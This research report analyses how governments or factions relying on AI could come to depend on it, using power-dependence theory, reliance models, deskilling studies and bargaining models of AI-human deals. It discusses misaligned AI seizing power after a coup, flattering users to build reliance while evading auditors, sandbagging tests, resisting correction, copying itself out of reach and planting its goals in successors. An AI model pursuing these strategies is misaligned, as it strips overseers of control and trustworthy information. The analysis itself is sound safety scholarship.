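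Forethought is mainly worried about people who misuse obedient AI, including AI whose makers have hidden its true loyalties. But it also considers plotters who unknowingly rely on a misaligned AI. It says their coup might well succeed for a time, "until the deceptively misaligned AI systems seize power themselves". In this report's terms, the plotters are the faction and the government they overthrow is the rival. The AI seizes power from the faction with the same assets that won the coup.

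All of this assumes AI far more capable than existed when the study appeared, and the study's scenarios are illustrations rather than evidence. The American record from 2026 supports parts of it. According to Glassman, the war with Iran increased the pressure to adopt AI. The defense secretary also halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing, according to Brennan Center research cited by Tom's Hardware. But most of the systems described so far read, draft and recommend, and none commands troops, so military AI in 2026 has much more access to information than authority to act on it.

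### Three hard cases

An AI adviser with no permission to act still gains a great deal of information and a role in decisions, which is a form of access. The Pentagon's Agent Network, for example, continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and offers commanders options within seconds. It "does not autonomously select or strike targets", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The commander can reject any option.

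Whether that place in the targeting process gives an AI power depends on how carefully people check its output. US policy requires humans to select every target. But when a US strike accidentally hit a girls' school in Iran, Defense One (2026) cited the strike as a sign that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it. The school's building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change. The bad data was therefore a human error, but the people with a veto did not catch it. Although a misaligned AI adviser could not act against a commander's wishes, it could still influence those wishes.

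The faction can easily end that influence by ignoring the adviser, as long as someone has a reason to be suspicious. A second, independent source of advice would provide one. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters who have taken control of it use it to tell those officers all at once that a coup already has broad support. No officer could find out the truth by asking a colleague.

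US Transportation Command, which moves American forces and supplies around the world, wants AI to help randomise its routes so that enemies find them harder to predict, according to DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026). Its commander warned that an enemy could manipulate the algorithms and cause "catastrophic decisions". Randomised routes are probably also harder for the command's own officers to check, which complicates oversight even if the government can switch the system off.

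Suppose the officers need ten days to resume planning by hand, and the government loses 3 units of power for each day of confusion during the war but only 0.1 in peacetime. It would then lose 30 units by switching the system off during the war and 1 unit by doing so afterwards. To keep the system on, it would concede anything worth less than 30 units in wartime but almost nothing in peacetime. The AI's leverage therefore nearly disappears after the victory, if the officers still remember how to do the work. A drone factory, by contrast, is likely to be more dangerous after the war, when its drones are no longer being used up against the rival's army.

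An AI that writes the code of its successors might have no passwords or factories, but it would still influence a system that may later receive both. If it could pass its goals on, the government could delete it after the war and still be left with a replacement that had the same goals, and each generation could pass them to the next. The government could end this influence only if people discovered the problem and had an older system they could trust to start again from. Forethought describes this kind of inheritance for loyalties that a human plants on purpose, and warns that auditors may miss them if their own AI is weaker than the developer's. A misaligned AI could do the same for itself, though this is an inference.

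But an AI that writes its successor's code might not be able to control its successor's goals, which human developers cannot yet do reliably. If the successor were more capable and had different goals, the AI, like the faction, would have helped create a stronger party that it could not hold to any bargain.

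## How a faction comes to depend on an AI

An AI that lost every password and factory on the day of victory would still have leverage if the government could no longer manage without its work. The sociologist Richard Emerson set out how dependence of this kind becomes power. Power belongs to a relationship, argued Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, so it means little to say that somebody "has power" without saying over whom. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could potentially overcome, and proposed a simple rule:

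A's power over B = B's dependence on A

B depends more on A the more B wants something that A can provide or block, and less the more easily B can get it elsewhere, taking into account the drawbacks of the alternatives.

Emerson did not specify exactly how the two factors combine. The simplest choice is to multiply the value of the help by the share of it that B could not replace. The next table shows this calculation for an AI that plans a government's supply routes, again with illustrative units.

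| Stage | Value of good planning | Share the staff could do alone | Dependence on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| Early in the war | 40 | 80% | 8 |
| Late in the war, after most planners have left | 40 | 25% | 30 |
| After the victory | 10 | 25% | 7.5 |

The war doubles the government's dependence on the AI because it doubles the value of good planning. Losing its planners then almost quadruples that dependence. Victory removes most of it, even though the planners are still gone. If the government relied on the AI for tax collection instead, the dependence would continue after victory, since a government needs to collect taxes as much after a war as during one.

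Power in Emerson's sense is only a potential, which becomes visible when A demands something that B would rather not do. If the government likes everything its AI proposes, the AI could have great power over it for years without anybody noticing. The power also extends beyond the area where the dependence arose. Emerson's example is a person who depends on someone for love and respect and follows them into crime. A government that needs an AI for its supplies might similarly give way on something unrelated, such as how closely its auditors inspect the AI.

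The weaker party can restore the balance by wanting less of what the stronger one offers or by finding other sources. It can also make the stronger party more dependent, for example by giving it status or by joining with others so that the stronger party has no alternative to them. Emerson distinguished these from "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its own values so that giving in hurts less. A government that decides it never wanted those audits will mind losing them less, but it still depends on the AI as much as before and is vulnerable to its next demand.

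### Hirschman on trade and influence

The economist Albert Hirschman had already described this kind of power between countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Any government can interrupt its country's trade with another, and he argued that the threat of doing so gives it influence. The amount of influence depends on how much the other country gains from the trade and on how long and painful the adjustment would be if the trade stopped. Two deals of equal value can therefore create very different amounts of influence. A country that buys oil on the world market can replace a seller in weeks, but one that has built its power stations around a neighbour's gas pipeline may need years.

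Liu and Yang (2025) tested Hirschman's predictions in *International Power* and found that countries that expect disputes adjust their trade to build up power over others. By their measure, China has outsized influence over its trading partners and the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest, according to the Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025).

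A party that expects a conflict may thus deliberately make others depend on it. Similarly, a misaligned AI that expects people to retrain it or switch it off has a reason to make itself hard to replace. But a government has the legal authority to close its borders, whereas an AI may have no way to withhold its work. Dependence would still protect such an AI, because a government that relies on it would lose as much by removing it as it would if the AI stopped working. However, the power to threaten a stoppage would belong to whoever could switch the AI off.

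### Oberman's model of an AI that only gives advice

People have often regarded an AI that can only talk as safe, since anyone can ignore what it recommends. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, built a mathematical model to test this idea. In each round, a person either acts on the AI's advice, with probability e, or does what they would have done anyway. The probability e measures the person's reliance, and the advice itself can change it:

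e(t+1) = (1 − d)e(t) + h(1 − e(t))

Here h is how strongly the advice builds reliance and d is how fast reliance fades. The factor 1 − e(t) makes reliance grow more slowly as it approaches 1. Oberman gives the example of someone who uses an AI for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them and after a year cannot find the way alone.

Suppose h is 0.15 and d is 0.05. These values are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them from data. Reliance starts at zero and tends towards h/(h + d), which is 0.75. It reaches 0.15 after one round and 0.37, about half its limit, after three. If the AI then stops building reliance, h becomes zero and reliance falls by 5% a round, so it takes about 14 rounds to halve. An army staff that met the AI once a week would need three weeks to get about halfway to the limit and more than three months to undo half of its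 reliance. The equation always produces some asymmetry of this kind, because the distance to the limit shrinks at the rate h + d, while reliance fades at the rate d alone.

Oberman measures control by what a person can guarantee no matter what the AI recommends. In the simplest version of the model, the person chooses in each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth nothing, and without advice would always choose the hard one. At a reliance of 0.75, the person can guarantee only 0.25 a round, because the AI might recommend the easy task. A benevolent AI would recommend the hard task and the person would still get 1, but the guarantee would remain 0.25 because the person could not resist if the advice changed. Emerson similarly treats power as a potential that may go unused.

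### When building reliance pays the adviser

The AI in Oberman's model maximises its user's approval and does not seek power. A user who already relies on the AI approves of the same answer more. In each round, the AI can give the most helpful answer or a more flattering, slightly less useful one that builds reliance. The flattering answer lowers approval by c in the current round, but each unit of reliance adds b to approval in every later round. The weight the AI gives to the next round relative to the current one is γ.

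One flattering answer to a new user raises reliance by h in the next round, and the increase then fades at the rate d. The extra approval, added up over all later rounds, is γbh/(1 − γ(1 − d)). This exceeds c when

γ > c / (bh + c(1 − d))

With b at 1, c at 0.1 and the earlier values of h and d, the threshold is about 0.41. An AI would therefore build reliance even if it cared a little less than half as much about each round as about the one before. If h is only 0.01 and reliance does not fade, the threshold rises to about 0.91, so only a patient AI would build reliance.

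The length of the relationship can also determine whether the AI's best policy is to build reliance. Suppose h is 0.01, reliance does not fade during a session, γ is 0.95, and a reset returns reliance to zero after each session. In a session of 15 rounds, a flattering answer in the first round can raise approval in the 14 rounds that follow. It adds 0.097 of approval, slightly less than the 0.1 the AI gives up by flattering. In a session of 16 rounds it adds 0.102, so the best policy changes from never building reliance to building it, although the AI's goals and its user are the same. With h at 0.15, building reliance would be the better policy in a session of just two rounds.

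Testing an AI in short conversations may therefore show little about how it would behave over a whole war. Oberman argues that how long an AI is deployed and how much it remembers matter as much to safety as its disposition. He also uses the model to compare caps on reliance with memory resets.

Timing makes the behaviour hard to catch. When reliance does not fade, the AI does best to build it early and then stop. With c and h both at 0.1, it stops when reliance reaches about 0.33 for γ = 0.6, 0.89 for γ = 0.9, and 0.99 for γ = 0.99. An auditor who arrived later would see only the most helpful answers. Even an early auditor might miss the problem, because an answer can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway.

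Several of the model's assumptions probably exaggerate the danger. In the model, reliance depends on how the AI cultivates it and not on the quality of its advice, but officers who lost a battalion to a bad plan would presumably trust the next one less. The model also assumes that a person who does not follow the advice ignores it completely, when in reality they might use it to improve their own plan. The approval bonus b is another assumption, and without it the AI has no reason to build reliance. The proof that control falls as reliance rises also requires that the AI can recommend anything the person could do, which is realistic for a system that can write any text.

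Oberman, however, assumes that people's ability to do the work without the AI stays the same. If they forget how to do it, their alternatives become worse, in Emerson's terms, even if they rely on the AI no more than before.

### Reliance in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, rated 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Anthropic's Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe problem, a potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones. In one pattern, users asked for ready-made romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, apparently sent them almost unchanged, and came straight back for the next instruction.

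Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, which supports Oberman's assumption that reliance brings approval. Among conversations on which users sent feedback, these also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the mix of users may have changed. But the researchers could analyse only single conversations, so they could not follow one person's reliance from week to week, which is what Oberman's equation describes.

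They also do not count every lost skill as a loss of power. Their example is a navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars but can still get wherever they want to go using GPS. That is reasonable for a person whose GPS will keep working. A navy in the same position depends on whoever controls the satellites, so by Emerson's rule it has lost power even if its ships never go off course.

### What happens when people lose the AI's help

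The best-known evidence about lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. It compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

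According to Fortune (2025), Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and suspected that overreliance contributed to it. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for these differences, but others could still have affected it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

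These doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, and they still worked without AI in nearly half of the examinations that the researchers counted after its introduction. They are unlikely to have lost much skill in three months. If AI did cause the decline, a change in attention seems more likely, and doctors could probably reverse that faster than a loss of skill.

A larger Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI, and measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

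| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first period and the last. The trial is better evidence than the Polish study in most respects, because the researchers planned it in advance and compared each doctor's results over a longer time. But the AI had not noticeably helped the experienced doctors while it was on, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. The two studies also used different AI systems and counted different growths.

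AI may even help beginners to learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied six doctors retrospectively and found that those who had trained with AI did better on quality measures when they later worked independently.

Doctors do not always defer to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, scored 76% on diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians must often have ignored its answers or failed to get good ones from it. Sánchez concluded that the evidence of harm from reliance does not show how large or lasting the harm is.

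Randomised experiments with volunteers give clearer evidence of cause and effect, but over a much shorter time. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 people for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available, then lost it without warning and had three more to solve. They solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who had worked alone throughout.

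Part of that gap may have come from how the researchers selected their data. They excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but not weak participants whom the AI had helped. A second experiment tested participants beforehand to avoid this, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The smaller gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

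How people used the AI seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems without it, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group that had no AI. People chose how to use it, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people themselves. The volunteers' pay also did not depend on their answers, so they had nothing to lose by giving up, whereas an officer whose planning system fails in the middle of a battle has every reason to keep trying.

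### From individuals to armies and governments

These studies measured doctors, consumers and paid volunteers, so any conclusion about an army or a government is an inference. Emerson's rule is the easiest to apply, because Emerson allowed the parties to be groups. Oberman's equation describes one person's habits, and a group can behave quite differently from its members.

Suppose a committee of five decides by majority, and each member independently follows the AI's advice with probability 0.75 and otherwise votes against it. The committee then follows the advice about 90% of the time. If the probability for each member is 0.25, the committee follows it about 10% of the time. Majority voting therefore reduces a government's reliance on the AI while most officials are sceptical, but increases it once most of them rely on the AI.

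An organisation can also lose a skill through turnover, even if no member's own ability declines. For example, an army might have 1,000 planners who can all work without AI. If a tenth of its planners leave each year and the replacements learn to plan only with AI, 590 people can still plan by hand after five years and 349 after ten. If a campaign needs 400 such people, the army loses the ability to run one without AI during the ninth year. A study that compared each planner with their earlier self, as the Norwegian trial did with doctors, would find no decline. Casualties or dismissals during a war could cause the same loss within a few months.

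Recovery is likely to take longer too. A doctor who has stopped looking carefully can start again the next morning, but an army that has closed its planning school has to find teachers before it can train anybody. That delay makes it harder for the army to stop using the AI.

Yet organisations can protect themselves in ways that individuals seldom do. An army can keep a unit that plans by hand, write manuals and hold exercises with its computers switched off. It has good reason to, since an enemy will try to disable its systems anyway. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that delegating work to AI does not by itself disempower people, because they can keep effective rights to decide, ways to replace the AI and institutions able to change the arrangement.

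War makes all of these alternatives harder to keep. Commanders have less time to question a recommendation, and planners held in reserve look like a waste when the front is short of officers. A government at war may therefore give up its alternatives just when it needs the AI most. Under Emerson's rule, greater need and fewer alternatives both increase the AI's power over the government.

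## What the AI still needs from its ally

The AI still relies on people for electricity, new chips and repairs, even as the government comes to rely on it, and people have something to bargain with for as long as it does. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, expected an AI that had escaped human control to need human industry for energy and hardware until robots became as dexterous and common as people. They thought a mutually beneficial deal with such an AI was possible but would probably hold only until the AI could take over.

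Bengio and colleagues base their argument on the balance of power. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each could destroy the other, and a predator that hunted its prey to extinction would starve. Neither restraint protects people from an AI that could safely defeat them and needs nothing from them. Bengio and colleagues compare such an AI to an invasive species, because developers design AI to do the work people do now.

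Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to work out how much an AI must need people for a deal with them to last. In biology, a mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners. Mohseni concludes that a mutualism between people and AI cannot last on exchange alone if AI becomes far more capable than people and stops depending on them.

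### Mohseni's bargaining model

All of humanity is one party in the model and AI is the other. They divide a single unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. If people hold a share x, their payoff is

1 − e^(−sx)

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people hold everything and s is 1, so their payoff is about 0.63. If AI makes their resources five times as productive, s is 5, and people reach 0.63 again with a fifth of all resources, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. In general, they need a share of 1/s to be no worse off than before.

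The AI turns its share into whatever it wants. It is fully productive only if people receive enough to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. Otherwise it produces a fraction θ of what it could, where θ is its independence. The AI's alignment, α, is the weight it gives to the human payoff as opposed to its own output. An AI with an α of zero gives people resources only in exchange for what they provide.

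People can also harm the AI if bargaining fails, for instance by destroying its data centres. Mohseni measures this harm, γ, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all resources and full human cooperation.

Much of the argument depends on the difference between a party's disagreement payoff and what it had before the two parties met. In the earlier two-period example, the government's disagreement payoff fell from 60 units before the war to 20 after the victory. The government can then secure only 20 units by walking away, and the other 40 are open to negotiation. A bargain can therefore be peaceful and acceptable to both sides and still leave one worse off than if they had never met.

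### How much the AI will pay for human cooperation

Under Proposition 1, an AI that does not care about people will give up at most a fraction 1 − θ of the resources to keep them working, where θ is the AI's independence, because that is the fraction of its output it loses if they stop cooperating. If people need a fifth of the resources, exchange can leave both sides better off only if the AI's independence is below 80%. This assumes that people can keep working with that share or less.

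If people can also impose costs on the AI, it will accept a human share of up to 1 − θ + γ. The next table applies this to an AI that could produce 100 units with all the resources and full cooperation, and to one ten times as capable.

| AI's full output | Independence | Output without people | Damage people could do | Output if bargaining fails | Output if it leaves people a fifth | Does it gain by leaving a fifth? |
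|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 70 | 0 | 70 | 80 | Yes |
| 100 | 90% | 90 | 0 | 90 | 80 | No |
| 100 | 90% | 90 | 15 | 75 | 80 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 15 | 885 | 800 | No |

Greater capability alone does not change the result. An AI with ten times the output and 70% independence would still gain by leaving people a fifth of the resources, because the value of their cooperation and the value of the resources it gives up both grow tenfold. But a threat of fixed size matters less as the AI's output grows, so damage of 15 units, which is enough to protect people from the weaker AI, is almost irrelevant to the stronger one.

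Mohseni does not count the case in the third row as a mutualism, since the AI would be better off with 90 units and no people. It shares with the people because they could hurt it. This matters to a government because an AI that shares only under threat has a reason to remove the threat.

### Bargaining power and a worse deal

Even an AI that depends completely on people might leave them less than a fifth. Proposition 2 concerns the AI's bargaining power, which includes advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position. In the model, the two sides agree on the division that maximises the product of their gains over their disagreement payoffs, with each gain weighted by that side's bargaining power.

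Suppose the AI can produce nothing without people, s is 5, and a breakdown would cost people half their former payoff. With equal bargaining power, people receive about 36% of the resources and are much better off than before AI. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, they receive about 8%, just enough to match the half they would keep after a breakdown.

If people would lose 80% of their former payoff in a breakdown, the AI can push their payoff down further, but it has to leave them enough to keep working. If that takes 5% of the resources, their payoff is about 35% of what it was before AI.

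To see how often bargaining power matters, Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. In 62% of them, a deal that benefited both sides was possible even if the AI did not care about people, but the two sides reached such a deal in only 37%. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities. In a separate example where people need a third of the resources, a deal that benefits both sides remains possible until the AI's independence reaches 67%. But people become worse off than before at about 34%, because the AI's bargaining power grows along with its independence.

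Competition between several AI systems for human cooperation can raise the human share to 1 − θ, but no further, because no AI will give up more for cooperation than it is worth.

### Halting before the AI becomes independent

In Proposition 5, after the first of two periods, people can halt the AI's development and keep the current deal. They do so if they foresee that the next deal would give them less. If they would halt at some level of the AI's independence and bargaining power, they would also halt at any higher level.

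Suppose people now hold half of the resources and s is 3, so their payoff is 0.78. The AI keeps half of its full output of 2. If development continues, its full output will rise to 100, s will rise to 10, and it will no longer need people. A deal that left people a fifth of the resources would then give them 0.86 and the AI 80, which is better for both than halting. But if the AI doesn't care about people, and they would lose 80% of what they had before AI in a breakdown, they can count on only 0.13. They therefore halt development, and both sides miss the gains from the deal.

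This is the commitment problem again. A binding promise from the AI would solve it, but Mohseni points out that the promise has to hold even if the AI later outthinks whoever enforces it. People are also more likely to get good terms while the AI still needs them.

Making the AI care somewhat more about people does not necessarily help. In one of Mohseni's examples, the share of possible second periods in which people halt development that could have benefited both sides rises from 65% when α is zero to 86% when it is 0.8. The partly aligned AI gives people such a good first deal that they have more to lose by continuing. These wasteful halts disappear only when α passes about 0.995.

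People also have to know when to stop an AI. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, every highly capable AI that values continuing to operate has a reason to deliberately do badly on tests, whether or not its goals match theirs. Mohseni shows that this happens when hiding its ability has little downside for the AI and highly capable AIs are not too common. A government would then learn little from testing its AI just when it had to decide what to do next.

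### Smith on comparative advantage

Smith (2024) argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people might keep well-paid work even if AI became better than them at every task. The reason is comparative advantage, which depends on what each party gives up by doing a job. In Smith's example, an AI could use a certain amount of computing power to produce $1,000 as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same time. Using the AI as a doctor wastes $1,000, so it makes sense to let the human see the patient.

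When he reposted the essay in 2026, Smith stressed that the argument works only if something limits AI that does not also limit people. Computing power could be such a limit, but energy could not, because people need it too. If more energy were all it took to make more computing power, it could be profitable to starve people and run more AI. Horses never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed because the land and human effort they needed became more valuable for other uses.

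Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that people add something to the AI's output. They also have to add more than the AI must give up to keep them as well off as before. Suppose people maintain the AI's servers, which frees 2% of its computing power and so adds 2% to its output. The AI will then give up at most 2% of the resources. If s is 5, people keep about 15% of their former payoff. They would be better off than before only if s were above 50.

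Smith anticipated part of this reply. He argued that as AI becomes more productive, its time becomes more valuable, and so does any work that saves its time. The same is true in Mohseni's model, but the resources that people use become more valuable to the AI at the same rate. The outcome depends on whether people's needs, as a share of all resources, shrink faster than their contribution does.

The reply therefore refutes the idea that comparative advantage guarantees people a good life. It does not refute Smith, who said only that good jobs were possible and assumed that people would own the AI and receive its profits. Smith also listed an AI that demanded ownership of its own means of production as a worry, and a misaligned AI that keeps factories after a war would be an example.

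### Salib and Goldstein on rights and trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Under current law an AI is property, and its owner can shut it down or change its goals at will. A misaligned AI that can plan ahead therefore has reason to strike first, and people have reason to strike before it does. In the paper's model, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if both hold back and 1,000 if both attack. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing, so both attack.

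Legal rights for AIs would let the two sides trade instead of attacking each other. People might trade computing power for a vaccine, and a court could enforce a bargain that small, but no court could enforce a promise not to destroy humanity. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each has gained more than it could have by attacking. Both sides would still attack if each expected the other to, but Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

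The calculation gives future trades the same weight as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just require more trades, but this holds only if the parties are very patient. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3,000, so attacking for 5,000 is better. Trading is better only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. That is almost 20% a year if the parties trade daily, but less than 1% a year if they trade monthly.

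Cooperation in the model also requires that trade have no known end. An AI that expects to stop needing people at a predictable date might therefore attack well before then.

Mohseni replies that legal rights support trade only while trading is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules, and that the gains from trade disappear as the AI stops depending on people. Salib and Goldstein largely accept this. They set aside AI so powerful that it needs nothing from people and risks nothing by attacking them, and they agree that an AI short of energy might let people "starve in the dark". But they expect the incentives for peace to last until AI is extremely powerful, partly because war is destructive.

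Mohseni is partly answering a different question from Salib and Goldstein, as another of their examples helps to show. In it, a war between people and an AI would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so fighting is worth 40% to each. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90%, fighting is worth 72% to the AI and 8% to people, and both prefer peace at any human share between 8% and 28%. If people need 20% to be as well off as before AI, more than half of that range leaves them worse off. Mohseni's reply therefore leaves the case for peace through trade mostly intact, but it shows that peace would not be enough to protect people's standard of living.

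### Barnett on an AI that no longer needs people

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) also favours legal rights for AI, arguing that an AI able to pursue its goals openly would have less reason to deceive or rebel. His example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. If it is roughly as capable as a human and can own property, it can make more paperclips by trading than by stealing and risking being shut down. Steven Byrnes objected in a comment that such an AI would still look for ways to break any rule that kept it from making more paperclips.

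According to Mohseni, Barnett also argues that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. Similarly, a government that wants nothing from a remote island has little reason to invade it. Mohseni accepts this for an AI that can get everything it wants without taking anything people have. People would no longer trade with the AI, but they would keep what they had before.

For other cases, Mohseni replies that an AI can harm people without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. Mohseni adds that people may want to be able to correct the AI, as well as have enough to live on. An AI with modest goals could easily feed everyone and still resist correction, because correction might stop it from reaching those goals.

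In Mohseni's model of this second case, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power accepts correction only if its alignment is at least

ρg / (ρg + c)

Here ρ is the probability that people use their control to correct the AI, g is how fully the AI would otherwise achieve its goal, and c is the weight people give to control. If g is 1 and c is 0.25, the AI needs an alignment of about 0.29 when the chance of correction is 10%, and 0.67 when it is 50%. The AI therefore has to care more about people to accept more effective oversight.

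The point about correction is the better reply for a government, because a government would hardly regard its country as safe if the country had plenty of food but no say over its weapons. But the point doesn't refute Barnett's claim that an AI with modest goals may have little reason to take people's resources.

### One faction instead of humanity

Mohseni's model mostly treats humanity as a single party, so applying it to one faction is an inference. The AI's independence then has to mean the share of its output it would keep without that faction's cooperation. Suppose the AI would lose 60% of its output if everyone stopped cooperating, but only 10% if the government did, because companies elsewhere would sell it chips and electricity. It would be 40% independent of humanity but 90% independent of the government. Mohseni shows that identical groups competing to supply the same input would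 each get only their disagreement payoff, which is what they would get without a deal.

The government may be able to harm the AI more than humanity in general can, at least early in the war. If the AI runs only in the government's data centres, the government can reduce its output to zero by switching it off. In terms of Proposition 1, γ equals θ, and the AI will accept any share, even if it needs no human labour. But if the AI copies itself to machines abroad and the government can then destroy only 5% of its output, an AI with 90% independence will give up at most 15%. Losing the ability to switch the AI off could therefore matter more to a faction than losing its place in the AI's supply chain.

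In Mohseni's model, life without the AI is the same as life before it, but a rival also makes the two differ. A government that is losing its war may be right to accept a deal that leaves it worse off than before the AI arrived, because refusing would be even worse. Halting becomes harder for the same reason. Proposition 5 assumes that people can keep their current deal by halting, but a government at war cannot keep its current position just by refusing the AI's next offer.

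The members of a faction may fare very differently too. In one of Mohseni's calculations, an elite of 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. Even if the AI cares about nobody, the elite stays above its former payoff until the AI's independence passes 92%. For the rest of the population to do the same, the AI needs an alignment of 0.81 when its independence is only 50%. Mohseni attributes this gap to the assumptions that most people have less bargaining power than the elite and would lose more in a conflict. A cabinet that controls the data centres might honestly report that its partnership with the AI is going well when its soldiers and taxpayers are already worse off.

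An AI may also need only a few people to cooperate. Bengio and colleagues point out that in a strict hierarchy, influencing the leaders is enough. They describe a misaligned AI that offers a dictator technological or political advantages in return for help with its own goals.

### Goals that are never satisfied

Mohseni assumes that AI will become more independent of people as it becomes more capable, and that the losses people can inflict on it will shrink relative to its output. Robots that could build and maintain the whole supply chain for computing would end AI's dependence on people. But that dependence might continue if new tasks for people keep appearing.

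How much people are left with also depends heavily on whether the AI can ever have enough resources to satisfy its goals. In the model, the AI values each additional unit of resources as much as the last, so an independent AI that does not care about people loses something by leaving them anything. If it had no use for more than 70% of the resources, it could leave people the other 30% without losing anything.

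Mohseni's claim that alignment would have to be almost perfect requires a stronger assumption: as the AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from another unit of resources must grow without limit relative to the value people would get from that unit. Suppose the AI is fully independent and people need a fifth of the resources. An AI with a full output of 10 then needs an alignment of at least 0.76 to leave them that much, and one with a full output of 1,000 needs at least 0.997. These figures depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs, but in any fixed units the required alignment approaches 1 as the AI becomes more capable.

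The results depend heavily on the assumption that the value of the AI's goal grows with its capability. When the AI was highly independent and had strong bargaining power, and people had much to lose from a breakdown, the median alignment required was 0.98 with that assumption and 0.51 without it. The requirement could also fall if people's own resources became more productive as fast as the AI did, because people would then need a smaller share. Mohseni doubts that this could continue indefinitely, since people will always need some land, food and energy.

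Nobody knows whether a misaligned AI would have goals of this kind. Mohseni cites the argument that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal, but an AI's goals need not be open-ended. Even an AI with a modest goal might seek extra resources as insurance against anyone who could stop it, such as a government with an off switch.

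## Who holds the power: the model, its developer or its operators

A government that relies on an AI depends on the model (the trained system), the developer (the company that trains the model and supplies new versions) and the operators (the officials who run it). Under Emerson's rule that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it, the government's need for the AI gives power to at least one of them, but does not determine which.

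The model holds the power if its own goals determine what help the government gets, and neither the developer nor the operators can make it behave differently. The developer holds the power if it can withdraw the model, change it or set conditions on its use. The operators hold the power if they can use the model against other people in the government, or keep it running when their superiors want it shut down. Only the first case poses the danger of misaligned AI, but a government could lose just as much to a company or a clique of officials.

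| Holder | How the holder could use the power | Evidence that would point to this holder | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Refuse work or do it badly to serve its own goals | Neither developer nor operators want the behaviour, and it survives retraining | Removing every copy and any successor with the same goals |
| Developer | Withdraw the model, retrain it or set terms | The government changes its policy to satisfy the company | A good enough model from another company |
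| Operators | Choose what the model works on and who sees the results | Officials with access prevail over people who outrank them | New officials, or wider access to the model |

It is hard to tell whether the model, its developer or its operators hold the power when all three favor the same action, so the best evidence comes from disagreements. If a model refuses to plan a raid, the refusal might come from the developer's training, the operators' instructions or the model's own goals. If the developer can retrain the model to plan the raid, the developer probably held the power. This evidence is weaker if the model could tell that people were checking, because a misaligned model might comply to avoid being replaced.

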